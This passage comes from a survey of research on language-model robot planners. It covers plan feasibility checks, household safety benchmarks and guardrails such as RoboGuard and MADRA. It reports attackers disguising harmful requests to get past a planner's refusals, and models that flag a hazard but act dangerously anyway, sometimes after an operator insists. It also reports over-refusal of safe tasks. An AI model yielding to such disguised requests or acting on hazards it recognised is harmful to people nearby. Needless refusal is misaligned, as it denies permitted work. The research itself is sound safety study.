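| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% → 24% | 1.97 → 1.08 | 0.50 → 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% → 26% | 4.88 → 1.66 | 1.66 → 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% → 0% | 5.44 → 4.38 | 1.09 → 0.92 |
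| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% → 1% | 4.42 → 4.12 | 1.73 → 1.32 |

The two largest gains in error-free plans are probably overstated, because some of the improvement may have come from additional reasoning. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort when it planned alone and at high effort with the longer prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 used its extended reasoning mode only with the longer prompt. The other four models kept the same settings, so their results are a cleaner test of the prompt. Immediate failures fell by 66% for DeepSeek and 45% for Gemini, but by only 19% for Llama and 7% for Qwen.

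Another explanation for the drop in latent failures is that the longer prompt gave the model part of the answer. It named specific hazards, including using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables, while the ordinary prompt did not mention food hygiene. A cook who knows which hazards matter could write such a prompt, but it would not protect against hazards that nobody had thought to list.

Weaker models may also be poor judges of their own plans. When each model reviewed its finished draft in the Self-Refine test, failures per plan rose for Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. *As Expected?* (2026) measured a related skill with a different model, Qwen3.6-Flash, which had to judge whether an action's result matched what it had expected. It agreed with human labels in 202 of 232 easy cases but in only 44 of 68 hard ones, where it had to interpret changes in the objects.

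### Newer planners, and a program that repairs the plan

Newer models still benefit greatly from an outside check on long tasks. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) stores the facts about a simulated home in a graph. The nodes are rooms, objects and the robot, and the links are relations such as "inside" or "holding". The program applies each step of a plan to this graph and stops at the first step whose preconditions are not met. It also requires the robot to close any container it has opened and to switch off certain appliances.

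Many of these errors have an obvious correction, which the program makes without calling the language model. If the robot is too far away to grasp a cup, the program inserts a step that moves it closer. If the cup is inside a closed cabinet, the program adds steps to go to the cabinet and open it. The language model receives only the errors that the program can't correct, and it can write at most five versions of the plan.

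Wang and colleagues separated the effect of repair from that of feedback, using two small open models on 100 tasks whose reference plans averaged 12.2 steps.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| planner alone | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| errors returned to the planner | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| automatic repair, no second request to the planner | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| automatic repair, then remaining errors returned | 88.8% | 91.8% |

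Repair helped the weaker model more than feedback did, and it used one request to the language model, compared with an average of 3.4 for feedback. An accurate error message is less useful to a planner that can't act on it, as GPT-5 Nano's results with PerceptTwin also suggested.

On 100 longer instructions, each combining two to five tasks, Wang and colleagues included two models newer than GPT-5.4:

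| Planner | Alone | With the full GAVEL system |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol alone did barely better than an open model with 8 billion parameters. The check raised both newer models to nearly 100% and added almost nothing to their planning time. On the full set of 500 instructions, Qwen3-8B with GAVEL still failed 38 times, but only five of those failures were plans that could not run. In 21 of the failures, the system had picked out the wrong objects from the instruction before planning began.

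The language model was still necessary. A version that derived its steps only from the difference between the starting graph and the goal graph succeeded on 60.2% of the 500 instructions. It failed on every instruction that needed an appliance, because the graphs don't show that washing a plate involves running the dishwasher.

These figures measure success in a simplified simulation whose rules cover the same nine actions as the graph, so a plan that GAVEL accepts should almost always work there. Wang and colleagues repeated the 100 single tasks in OmniGibson, a more detailed simulator, and every outcome matched. Both tests treated a grasp as a single symbolic action, so they show that the check removes logical errors, such as reaching into a closed cabinet, but they did not test whether the arm can reach the cup. The SIMPACT trial is still the stronger evidence on physical errors. In that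 trial, simulated physics raised the same planner's success rate on a real arm from 14% to 71%.

### Switching a rule check on and off

If the same rules check a plan and score it, a mistake in the rules goes unnoticed. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by scoring plans with information that its checker never received. The score was the share of steps that AI2-THOR, a separate household simulator, accepted. The checker is about 250 lines of ordinary code that records where the robot is, what it has found and is holding, and what is open or switched on.

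The planners used small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Bui and colleagues ran the check on 38 tasks with four of these models, and it blocked 206 steps. For a planner that wrote its plan in one go, the share of accepted steps rose by 10.7 percentage points. For three planners that already reasoned step by step or divided the task into parts, the share rose by 1.6 to 8.1 points, and none of these gains was statistically significant. These three planners made fewer of the mistakes the check catches.

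On a separate set of 305 VirtualHome tasks with its own scoring, the check raised the share of plans that could run by 3.7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The plans were no more likely to reach the goal, since the check only tests whether each step is allowed.

These gains are far smaller than GAVEL's, partly because the SAGE checker tracks little. It tests whether the plan looks for an object before picking it up, but not whether the object exists. In a set of harder tasks, about half of a 7-billion-parameter model's steps named an object that was not in view, both with SAGE and with a competing planner that lacked the checker.

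### An exact simulator that the planner may ignore

A correct prediction does not help if the planner misuses it. Qian and colleagues gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of the environment to try out actions in. The tasks included moving objects with a robot arm, finding a place in a house, and pushing boxes in a puzzle game. Average success rose from 47% to 48% for GPT-5 and from 41% to 43% for GPT-5 Mini, stayed the same for one model, and fell for the other six.

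Using the simulator more often didn't raise success rates. Llama 4 Maverick used it in over 99% of episodes, and its success fell from 35% to 27%, a larger drop than the "up to 5%" in Qian and colleagues' abstract. When they required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four types of task. Models with access to the simulator often planned the same action repeatedly without carrying it out.

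In these tests, the language model decided what to simulate and how to interpret the result. GAVEL instead used a program to check every step and make the simple corrections. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the tasks and models also differed.

### Why 99% and 13% can both be right

On some benchmarks, impossible plans have almost disappeared. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best models, without any check, wrote feasible plans for more than 99% of tasks. But on SIMMER, GPT-5.4 wrote error-free plans for only 13% of the recipes.

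Plan length accounts for part of the gap. The typical plan in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has about five actions, compared with nearly 27 in SIMMER. If every action is equally likely to be wrong and errors are independent, a planner that gets all n actions right with probability P gets each one right with probability P^(1/n). A 99% success rate over five actions therefore implies 99.8% per action, which would still give about 95% over 27 actions. In SIMMER, 26% of GPT-5.4's plans had no immediate failure, which implies about 95% per action and would give about 78% over five. So GPT-5.4 made many more mistakes per action in SIMMER, and the longer plans further increased the chance of failure.

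Reasoning effort is one likely cause. GPT-5.4 ran at low effort in the basic SIMMER test, while the GPT-5 that scored above 99% ran at its highest setting. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of Zhang and colleagues' tasks for which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced feasible plans by 47.8 percentage points. However, two Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning on.

The prompts also differ. Zhang and colleagues state every precondition and effect, and nearly every action they list is needed for the task. When they added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, feasibility fell by an average of 15 points across seven models, although GPT-5 Mini's feasibility stayed nearly perfect. SIMMER's basic prompt also states the preconditions, so missing rules can't explain its immediate failures, but they can explain many of its latent ones. For example, the prompt doesn't state that raw chicken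 contaminates a cutting board.

The benchmarks measure different things. Zhang and colleagues score danger separately from feasibility, while SIMMER counts a plan as error-free only if it avoids both immediate and latent failures. If SIMMER counted only immediate failures, GPT-5.4's share of acceptable plans would rise from 13% to 26% without the prediction prompt and from 54% to 62% with it.

GAVEL's long instructions fall between these cases. Each consists of several tasks of about five steps, and failing one task fails the whole instruction. If tasks failed independently, GPT-5.6 Sol's 24.6% success rate on instructions with three or four tasks would correspond to 63% to 70% per task, still far below 99%. One possible reason is that GAVEL requires plans to close containers and switch off appliances, but Wang and colleagues don't list this rule among the information the planner receives.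 They break down the remaining errors only for Qwen3-8B, so the newer models' unaided plans could have failed because they broke this rule or because they included impossible steps.

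## Is a plan that can be carried out also safe?

Suppose a robot is holding a knife at a kitchen table, a small child is standing next to the table, and someone asks the robot to put the knife down. SayCan would rate the skill highly because it always gives putting something down an affordance score of 1. A precondition checker would confirm that the robot holds the knife and is near the table. A physics simulator would show the knife coming to rest on the tabletop. All three results are correct, but the plan is unsafe because it leaves the knife within the child's reach.

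The child's position would lower the affordance score only if it made the robot more likely to drop the knife. A higher score therefore means the knife is more likely to end up within the child's reach.

Zhang and colleagues use this example to introduce DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks released in April 2026. The short plan is to go to the table and put the knife on it. A longer plan is to go to the table, open its drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans do what the person asked, but only the longer one keeps the knife away from the child.

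### A danger counter that the planner cannot see

Each DESPITE task is written in PDDL, with preconditions and effects like those in the mug example. Zhang and colleagues add a counter, d, that starts at 0, and they attach danger conditions to some of the actions. If an action's danger condition holds in the state just before the action, the counter goes up:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if the danger condition of aᵢ holds in sᵢ₋₁, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

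Putting the knife on the table increases the counter d by δ if the child is near the table, but not otherwise. A plan is safe if it is feasible and d is still 0 at the end. Past dangers stay in the count, so a robot that leaves the knife there while the child is near has failed even if it later picks the knife up.

The planner's prompt gives the goal, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the starting facts, including that a child is near the table. It leaves out the counter and the danger conditions, so the planner has to work out that a knife and a child should not be close together. A validator program then runs the finished plan with the danger conditions included. The scoring uses no language model, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

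A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the tasks and their danger conditions, using household planning benchmarks, injury records from US emergency departments and a database of social norms. Planning software had to find both a safe and an unsafe plan for every task. At least one person then reviewed each task that passed, and the reviewers rejected about a third of them. The verdicts are repeatable, but they depend on what the model and the reviewers considered dangerous. Some of the dangers are mild, such as adding salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is.

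### Four measures and a worked example

Zhang and colleagues report four percentages for each planner.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, F | plans that reach the goal, whether or not they cause harm |
| Safety, S | plans that reach the goal and trigger no danger |
| Safety precision, SP | safe plans as a share of feasible plans, S / F |
| Safety intention, SI | plans that trigger no danger when the validator lets every action go ahead |

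Safety intention is meant to separate carelessness about safety from poor planning. Before each action, the validator changes the state so that the action's preconditions hold, then applies the effects as usual. Suppose a planner tells the robot to put the knife on the table but leaves out the step that sends the robot there first. The plan is infeasible, so it can't count towards S, but the relaxed run still shows that it would have left the knife beside the child.

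Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote feasible plans for 93.0% of the test tasks and safe plans for 44.8%. Its safety precision was 44.8 / 93.0, or 48.2%, so more than half of its feasible plans were unsafe. Its safety intention was 50.3%. Multiplying feasibility by safety intention gives 0.930 × 0.503 = 46.8%, two points above the measured safety rate. Zhang and colleagues found that the safety rate was approximately feasibility times safety intention across all 23 models they tested, and that this product explained 99% of the variation in safety rate.

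### Planners that almost never fail and often endanger someone

The main test used 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models. Zhang and colleagues ran the closed models in November 2025, and stronger planners have appeared since. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Planner | F | S | SP | SI | F × SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
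| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning on | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 41.2% | 52.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning on | 22.5% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed to write a feasible plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it wrote dangerous plans for 28.3% according to the paper's abstract, or 28.7% according to its body. The difference equals the share of infeasible plans, so the larger figure probably includes them. GPT-5 had the best safety rate of any model, but only 81.4% of its feasible plans were safe.

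Among the 18 open models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. Each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to feasibility and 4.5 to safety intention. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 99.3% feasibility only with reasoning turned on, so size alone did not produce that score. Reasoning raised the model's safety intention much less than its feasibility, from 46.4% to 56.9%.

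GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were the only models with a safety intention above 70%. All three are closed models that reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues can't explain why these three scored higher, because the models' developers describe safety training only in general terms.

The features that made a task hard to plan differed from those that made it hard to plan safely. Longer tasks mainly reduced feasibility. Safety suffered most when the safe plan needed more actions than the dangerous one. Models also had more trouble avoiding social harms than physical dangers, although the social tasks needed slightly shorter plans on average. GPT-5's safety rate was 86.9% for physical dangers and 63.5% for social harms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Adding irrelevant actions to the task descriptions cut GPT-5 Mini's safety rate by 22.9 points but barely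 changed how often its plans were feasible.

These percentages don't estimate how often a household robot would endanger someone. They could be too high because every task contains a danger, unlike most chores, and the main test used the difficult tasks. They could also be too low because the planners received a complete and correct list of facts, while a real robot would have to notice the child through its cameras.

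### How much the multiplication explains

S equals F × SP by definition. Zhang and colleagues found that SI can replace SP, which would mean that planners avoid danger about as often in plans that fail as in plans that work.

The approximation S ≈ F × SI holds almost automatically for the strongest planners. Safety intention and safety agreed on every feasible plan that Zhang and colleagues checked, so if nearly all of a model's plans are feasible, SI and SP must be nearly equal. For the weakest planners, both S and F × SI must be close to 0. Only the models in between test the approximation, and for them the product is too high. It predicts 27.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 21.6%, and 11.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B, which scored 3.2%.

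One probable reason is that many infeasible plans are incomplete. A plan that stops before the robot puts the knife anywhere triggers no danger, so it counts as safe under safety intention (SI). A weak planner's SI score may therefore reflect missing steps as well as caution. The main result still holds, because the large gap between feasibility and safety among the strongest models doesn't depend on the approximation.

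### What a feasibility check would change

Zhang and colleagues tested language models without a simulator, affordance score or other verifier, and they point out that systems with such checks may behave differently. Their results show that feasibility and safety are separate properties of a plan, but not that simulators fail to make plans safer.

Still, the figures give an estimate of what a feasibility check alone could do. For every 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 wrote 5 infeasible plans, 185 dangerous ones and 810 safe ones. A perfect feasibility check would stop the 5 infeasible plans and pass all 185 dangerous ones. With Llama 3.1 405B, it would stop 475 plans and pass 525, of which 309 would be dangerous.

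A check that repairs infeasible plans would make the robot more useful, but the robot would also do harm more often. The safety-intention run roughly simulates a program that adds the missing steps to all of Llama's infeasible plans without making Llama any more cautious. With such a program, safe plans would rise from 216 to about 520 per 1,000, and dangerous plans that the robot could carry out would rise from 309 to about 480.

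Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025), in *VESTABENCH*, tested planners that did receive feedback from a simulator. One part of the benchmark has 100 household tasks, 30 of which are harmful requests that the planner should avoid. GPT-4.1 Mini either wrote the whole plan at once or chose one action at a time and saw the result of each. The safety rate covers rules such as switching off the toaster after use.

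| GPT-4.1 Mini | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| whole plan at once | 10% | 8% |
| one action at a time, with simulator feedback | 42% | 24% |
| the same, with written reasoning and one review by GPT-4.1 | 54% | 38% |

Feedback tripled the safety rate, but success rose faster, and the gap between them grew from 2 points to 18. The review narrowed the gap slightly. On another 50 tasks without harmful requests, the same method raised success from 32% to 78% and safety from 32% to 74%, so the gap stayed small. Better grounding can therefore produce many more safe plans because more plans work. Whether it also produces more dangerous ones depends on how many hazards the tasks contain and whether the feedback mentions them. Feedback that reports only failed preconditions likewise misses SIMMER's latent hazards, such as a contaminated cutting board.

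Some systems check separately whether a plan can be carried out and whether it is safe. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026), a vision-language model writes 12 plans for each scene. The program discards plans that are badly formed, name objects that don't exist or require positions the arm can't reach. A separate score penalises plans that bring the robot too close to something fragile. No selection method exceeded 0.87 for safety, because in two scenes none of the 12 plans was safe.

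### Weak planners can look careful

A robot that can't finish a harmful plan does less damage, so a test that counts only damage may make it look cautious. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine robot-planning systems, all using GPT-4, openly hazardous instructions in a simulated home, such as breaking a vase. Six of the systems refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks, and the most cautious refused 10%.

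One system, CoELA, reached the harmful goal in 16% of the harmful tasks, while another, Lota-Bench, reached it in 60%. Neither refused any of the tasks, and CoELA's rate was lower because it was worse at carrying out its plans. Replacing GPT-4 with three open models changed the average refusal rate by less than three percentage points. These models have long been superseded, so the low refusal rates are out of date, but a low rate of harm is still hard to interpret because it can result from poor execution.

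*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models on 243 household tasks that take about 22 steps on average. Each scene contains around 96 objects and 12 possible hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or an expired potato. A text simulator checks for hazards at each action and again at the end, when an open fridge or a burner left on also counts as a hazard. Every task has at least one safe solution.

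In the basic test, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, each avoided every hazard in 37.4% of their plans. But Gemini completed 93.4% of the tasks and Qwen3-4B only 30.0%. Farag and colleagues found that 35.8% of Gemini's plans and 11.9% of Qwen3-4B's both succeeded and avoided every hazard.

| Planner | Completed safely, basic prompt | Completed safely, with safety help |
|---|---|---|
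| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 25.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.6% | 30.6% |

The help consisted of example plans that avoided hazards, written safety guidelines, and a request to review the plan before execution. The same models could therefore avoid much of the danger in their basic plans. But the added caution led some of them to complete fewer tasks. GPT-5 Mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with the basic prompt and 60.9% with all the help. Without the review, it completed 53.1% of the tasks safely, more than with all the help.

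### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Farag and colleagues also asked the models to judge single actions, given a description of the surroundings. Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of the actions correctly and caught 91.8% of the unsafe ones. But when it planned whole tasks, only about half of its plans avoided every hazard, even with the safety help.

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise danger in isolation but struggle to avoid it throughout a long plan. Accumulated errors may explain part of this gap. A model that handled each of 12 hazards correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would handle all 12 correctly only 37% of the time. This comparison is rough because not every plan involves every hazard, but a high score on single actions would not guarantee safe plans even if the model used all its knowledge.

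*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing models' answers and actions for the same scene. The simulated kitchens contained hazards, such as a phone lying in the sink where the robot was about to wash a butter knife. One copy of a model had to say whether the scene contained a hazard, and another had to choose the robot's next action. The correct action was to deal with the hazard first. The models saw a picture of each scene and, in one version of the test, an accurate text description of the visible objects.

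With the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards and acted on 60.1%, though Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran it on only 100 examples because of the cost. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 57.2% and acted on 19.7%. For misused appliances, it recognised 75.7% and acted on 0.7%. Poor planning in general can't explain this, since Qwen3-VL-32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard.

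The comparison is stricter for actions than for answers, because a planner that meant to remove the phone later rather than immediately would have failed. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes with no planted hazard, so a tendency to report hazards may have helped them recognise the real ones. However, an answer counted only if it described the right hazard.

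Torres-Fonseca and colleagues passed a warning from one copy of Qwen3-VL-32B to another copy that chose the actions. The second copy dealt with 71.1% of the misused appliances, but its average across all hazards rose only to 32.5%, and on fire hazards it fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. A separate judge can warn a planner about hazards the model can already recognize, but the planner still has to choose the right action.

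The newest models with results of this kind, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, were tested in a benchmark that Alt published in November 2026. In one task, which closely resembles the knife example, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 trials when they answered a single question or wrote a complete plan, and in 69 of 120 trials when they controlled a robot step by step, in text or in a simulator.

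Across all eleven tasks, models chose the dangerous action in 14% of trials when Alt asked in chat what an imagined robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. These figures include trials in which a model refused at first but complied when the operator insisted. The three open models account for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%.

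In 73% of the trials that ended in a dangerous action, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. That share was 55% when models controlled the robot step by step, partly because Alt's classifier had less of their reasoning to read. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they may perform better at higher effort.

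## What lets a check catch dangerous plans as well as impossible ones?

A check can stop a robot from leaving a knife beside a child only if it includes the information that this is dangerous, which preconditions and the laws of physics do not provide. Designers have supplied that information by writing rules, training a network on examples of damage, and asking language models whether a plan is dangerous. Each method misses some dangers, and some methods also make the robot refuse harmless work.

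### Rules that a program can test

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, introduced RoboGuard, which starts from a few rules in ordinary language. In the main tests there were three: do not physically harm anyone, respect privacy, and stay away from hazardous areas. None of them names a particular person or room, so a program can't test a plan against them directly. RoboGuard first translates them for the current scene:

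1. The robot's map lists the regions and objects it has found, including people, and how they connect.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the rules, the map and the list of actions available to the robot. It never sees the user's request.
3. For each rule, the model writes its reasoning and one or more formulas in linear temporal logic, the notation that VerifyLLM also uses.
4. A program joins the formulas together and tests the planned actions against them in order.

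One of the formulas is

G(!goto(person_1))

where G means "always" and ! means "not". In words, the robot never goes to person 1.

The robot in these tests only moved and inspected things, but the method would also suit the knife task from DESPITE. With the child on the map, the model could write G(!place(knife, table)). The program turns this formula into a small machine with two states, "kept" and "broken", and reads the plan one action at a time. The machine stays in "kept" when the robot goes to the table, but switches permanently to "broken" when the robot puts the knife there. The program accepts only plans that end in "kept", so it rejects this plan and accepts the one that puts the knife in the drawer.

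Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard then follows the user's wishes as far as the rules allow, an idea they take from earlier work on conflicting instructions. The algorithm in their paper is simpler. It returns the plan if the plan passes, and only the safety formulas otherwise. A robot that stands still satisfies every "never" formula, so this algorithm would not find the drawer, and the planner would have to propose it.

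A formula can also be weaker than the rule it stands for. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, the model wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1)))

where → means "if … then" and F means "at some point from now on". The model's written reason was that the robot must leave immediately, but F sets no deadline. The formula also refers to actions and not to positions. It rejects a plan that ends with going to the doorway, but it accepts one in which the robot goes there and then inspects a nearby plant without moving away.

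### From 92% to 2.3%

The planner was also GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it seven kinds of harmful request, such as colliding with a person, each worded ten ways, in three types of simulated environment. Without RoboGuard, the planner complied with plainly worded requests 1.25% of the time. When an attacker disguised the requests to get past its refusals, the robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's formulas and the map. These tests covered deliberate misuse, so they give little evidence of how often the check would catch a careless mistake by an honest user's robot.

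Much of this resistance probably comes from hiding the request from the model that writes the formulas, so that the attacker's story never reaches it. PerceptTwin's judge, by contrast, does read the request. Written reasoning also mattered. In a test set in an office, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote the formulas without reasoning first. In one such case, it left out the rule about a person and wrongly banned the doorway altogether.

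The robot completed all ten kinds of safe task, such as finding a place to sit, with and without RoboGuard. But a check that wrongly refused one safe task in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time. The tasks were also unlikely to trigger a wrong refusal, because RoboGuard's formulas banned inspecting a knife, a hammer or a drill, and none of the tasks involved a tool. The same ban would make a kitchen robot useless for cooking.

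Each RoboGuard check takes one language-model call of about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens. On a physical wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 disguised harmful requests, all of which the robot had carried out without it. In one trial, the map initially contained no people, so there was no formula about people and the robot was free to explore. Once its camera detected a person, a new formula blocked the plan to drive into them. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula to block that plan.

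### Rules for dangers that the designer did not foresee

RoboGuard still needs a designer to write the general rules and a map to apply them to. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, remove the map and most of the rules. Their system, CORE, gives a vision-language model the camera image and a broad guideline, such as following the social norms of pedestrians. If the model sees a wet-floor sign, it can mark the area around the sign as unsafe. A second network finds the sign's pixels, and a program projects the safe and unsafe areas onto a grid of the floor. For each cell it computes

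probability that the cell is safe = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

and the robot may enter only cells above a threshold. CORE then chooses the movement closest to the one the robot's controller wanted, subject to a limit on how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe area. It therefore does change the robot's behaviour as little as possible, though it works on movements during execution and not on a finished plan. It prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that could not work out rules from the scene. The tests covered only driving around, and the guarantee assumes that the robot notices a hazard before entering it.

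*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a check for household actions that also handles timing. Before each action, a vision-language model looks up similar hazards in a store of examples and writes short tests as program code, such as whether a microwave contains a metal fork before the robot switches it on. The model also infers deadlines from the instruction, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on, whereas RoboGuard's "at some point" sets no deadline. If the robot misses a deadline, the program inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. The researchers report 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than with the leading alternatives, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

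### A predictor trained on collisions

Nobody has to write a rule for each object if a network can learn from examples which actions do damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planner*, trained one in a simulator. They placed objects and the robot at random, ran each of the robot's skills, and counted collisions:

risk of using skill i on object o = collisions between the robot and the other objects + collisions among the objects

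The network predicts this number from an image of the scene and five views of the object, with a separate output for each skill. A part already trained on ordinary photographs turns the images into features and stays fixed, so only a small part has to learn about collisions.

At each step, the program predicts the risk of every skill on every object within reach. It gives the planner, GPT-4V, a ranking in words, such as that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is next, because Li and colleagues thought the numbers would be hard for it to interpret. GPT-4V then chooses a step, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

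A ranking doesn't show how large the risks are. If every option would knock something over, one still ranks as the safest, and the planner gets no signal to stop. The planner may also not follow the ranking. Like SayCan's affordance score, the prediction covers only the next skill, so it can't show that a careful placement now will cause a collision two steps later.

In simulated homes, a mobile robot moved objects to or from a table, a counter or a chair. The easy version had three objects nearby, and the hard one had at least five. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

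| Task | Collisions per run, without predictor | With predictor | Success, without predictor | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table, easy | 3.80 | 2.44 | 67% | 70% |
| table, hard | 5.42 | 4.33 | 80% | 73% |
| counter, easy | 2.63 | 2.07 | 40% | 40% |
| counter, hard | 3.20 | 1.73 | 40% | 40% |
| chair, easy | 2.30 | 1.26 | 95% | 90% |
| chair, hard | 10.59 | 6.21 | 83% | 82% |

Collisions fell by 35% on average, from 4.7 to 3.0 per run, but average success also fell, from 67.5% to 65.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the lost successes to longer plans, because moving obstacles out of the way adds skills that can fail. The robot still hit something more than once per run in every setting.

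They then used the same predictor, without further training, for a physical arm that had to pick one object out of clutter. A disturbed object counted as one point and a toppled one as two. With the predictor, the average score over ten runs fell from 2.0 to 0.2 with three objects, from 4.2 to 1.0 with five, and from 2.1 to 1.0 with seven. When the seven objects were tightly packed, the planner without the predictor reached straight for the target and failed every time. With the predictor, the robot cleared a path first and succeeded in 70% of runs. Here the safer plan was also the only one that worked, unlike in the example of the knife and the child.

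The arm used hand-written skills rather than the ones whose collisions the network had learned to predict, so the improvement suggests that the network had mostly learned which arrangements of objects are risky. But its risk estimate covers only contact between things, so it would assign a very low risk to a knife laid gently beside a child.

### Asking language models for a verdict

Language models have learned a lot about household dangers from text, so a designer can ask one whether a task is safe. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) compared several ways of asking GPT-4. The tests took place in simulated homes, but the models judged safety from text, without simulating the task first. Ordinary planners refused fewer than 10% of unsafe household instructions. A prompt telling the model to reason about safety raised the refusal rate for unsafe instructions to 85%, but the model also refused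 up to 40% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 32% of the safe tasks.

MADRA replaces the single answer with a debate among several language models. Each model labels the instruction safe or unsafe and gives a reason. Another model scores each reason from 0 to 100 on its logic, coverage of possible risks, evidence and clarity. The evidence score drops if the reason relies on an invented detail, such as a broken wire. The debaters see the scores and may change their labels. The debate ends when they agree, or with a majority vote after three rounds. With GPT-4, MADRA refused 92% of unsafe instructions, and the robot completed 73% of the safe tasks.

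The debate makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the prompt, but still makes many. Half of the 800 instructions in one of its test sets were safe but closely resembled unsafe ones, for example putting a ceramic bowl in the microwave instead of a metal one.

| Model | Unsafe instructions refused: prompt | Debate | Safe instructions refused: prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 92.1% | 45.6% | 28.2% |
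| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.1% | 91.2% | 31.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 96.8% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 92.4% | 20.1% | 15.3% |

The choice of models also affects the balance between refusing unsafe instructions and accepting safe ones. In VirtualHome, one combination of debaters and scorer refused 3.5% of safe instructions and 67.5% of unsafe ones, while another refused 35.8% of safe instructions and 93.0% of unsafe ones. The debaters agreed before any discussion in 62% of cases, so discussion could improve only the other 38%. A debate takes 10 to 15 seconds and about 5,000 tokens, which is acceptable once before a task but not before every movement.

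MADRA checks the instruction for danger before a plan exists, so its debaters don't review the plan's individual steps. "Put the knife down" is harmless in itself, and whether the debaters object to it depends on whether the room description mentions a child. They don't get to assess the later step that puts the knife on the table.

*SafeMind* (2025) describes a system that checks for safety at three points: when the planner reads the instruction, after it writes a plan, and after the plan is turned into a list of actions. The system searches a store of 300 sentences for relevant warnings, each giving a cause and a consequence, such as that water can short-circuit electronic devices. GPT-4o then plans with these warnings in view. The system avoided violations in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for ReAct, the safest of five other GPT-4o planners. Its success rate was 93.8%, against 87.1%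 for ReAct. Calculating from the paper's figures, the system with all three checks switched off scores about 41% for safety and 93% for success, so here the checks improved safety with almost no effect on task completion.

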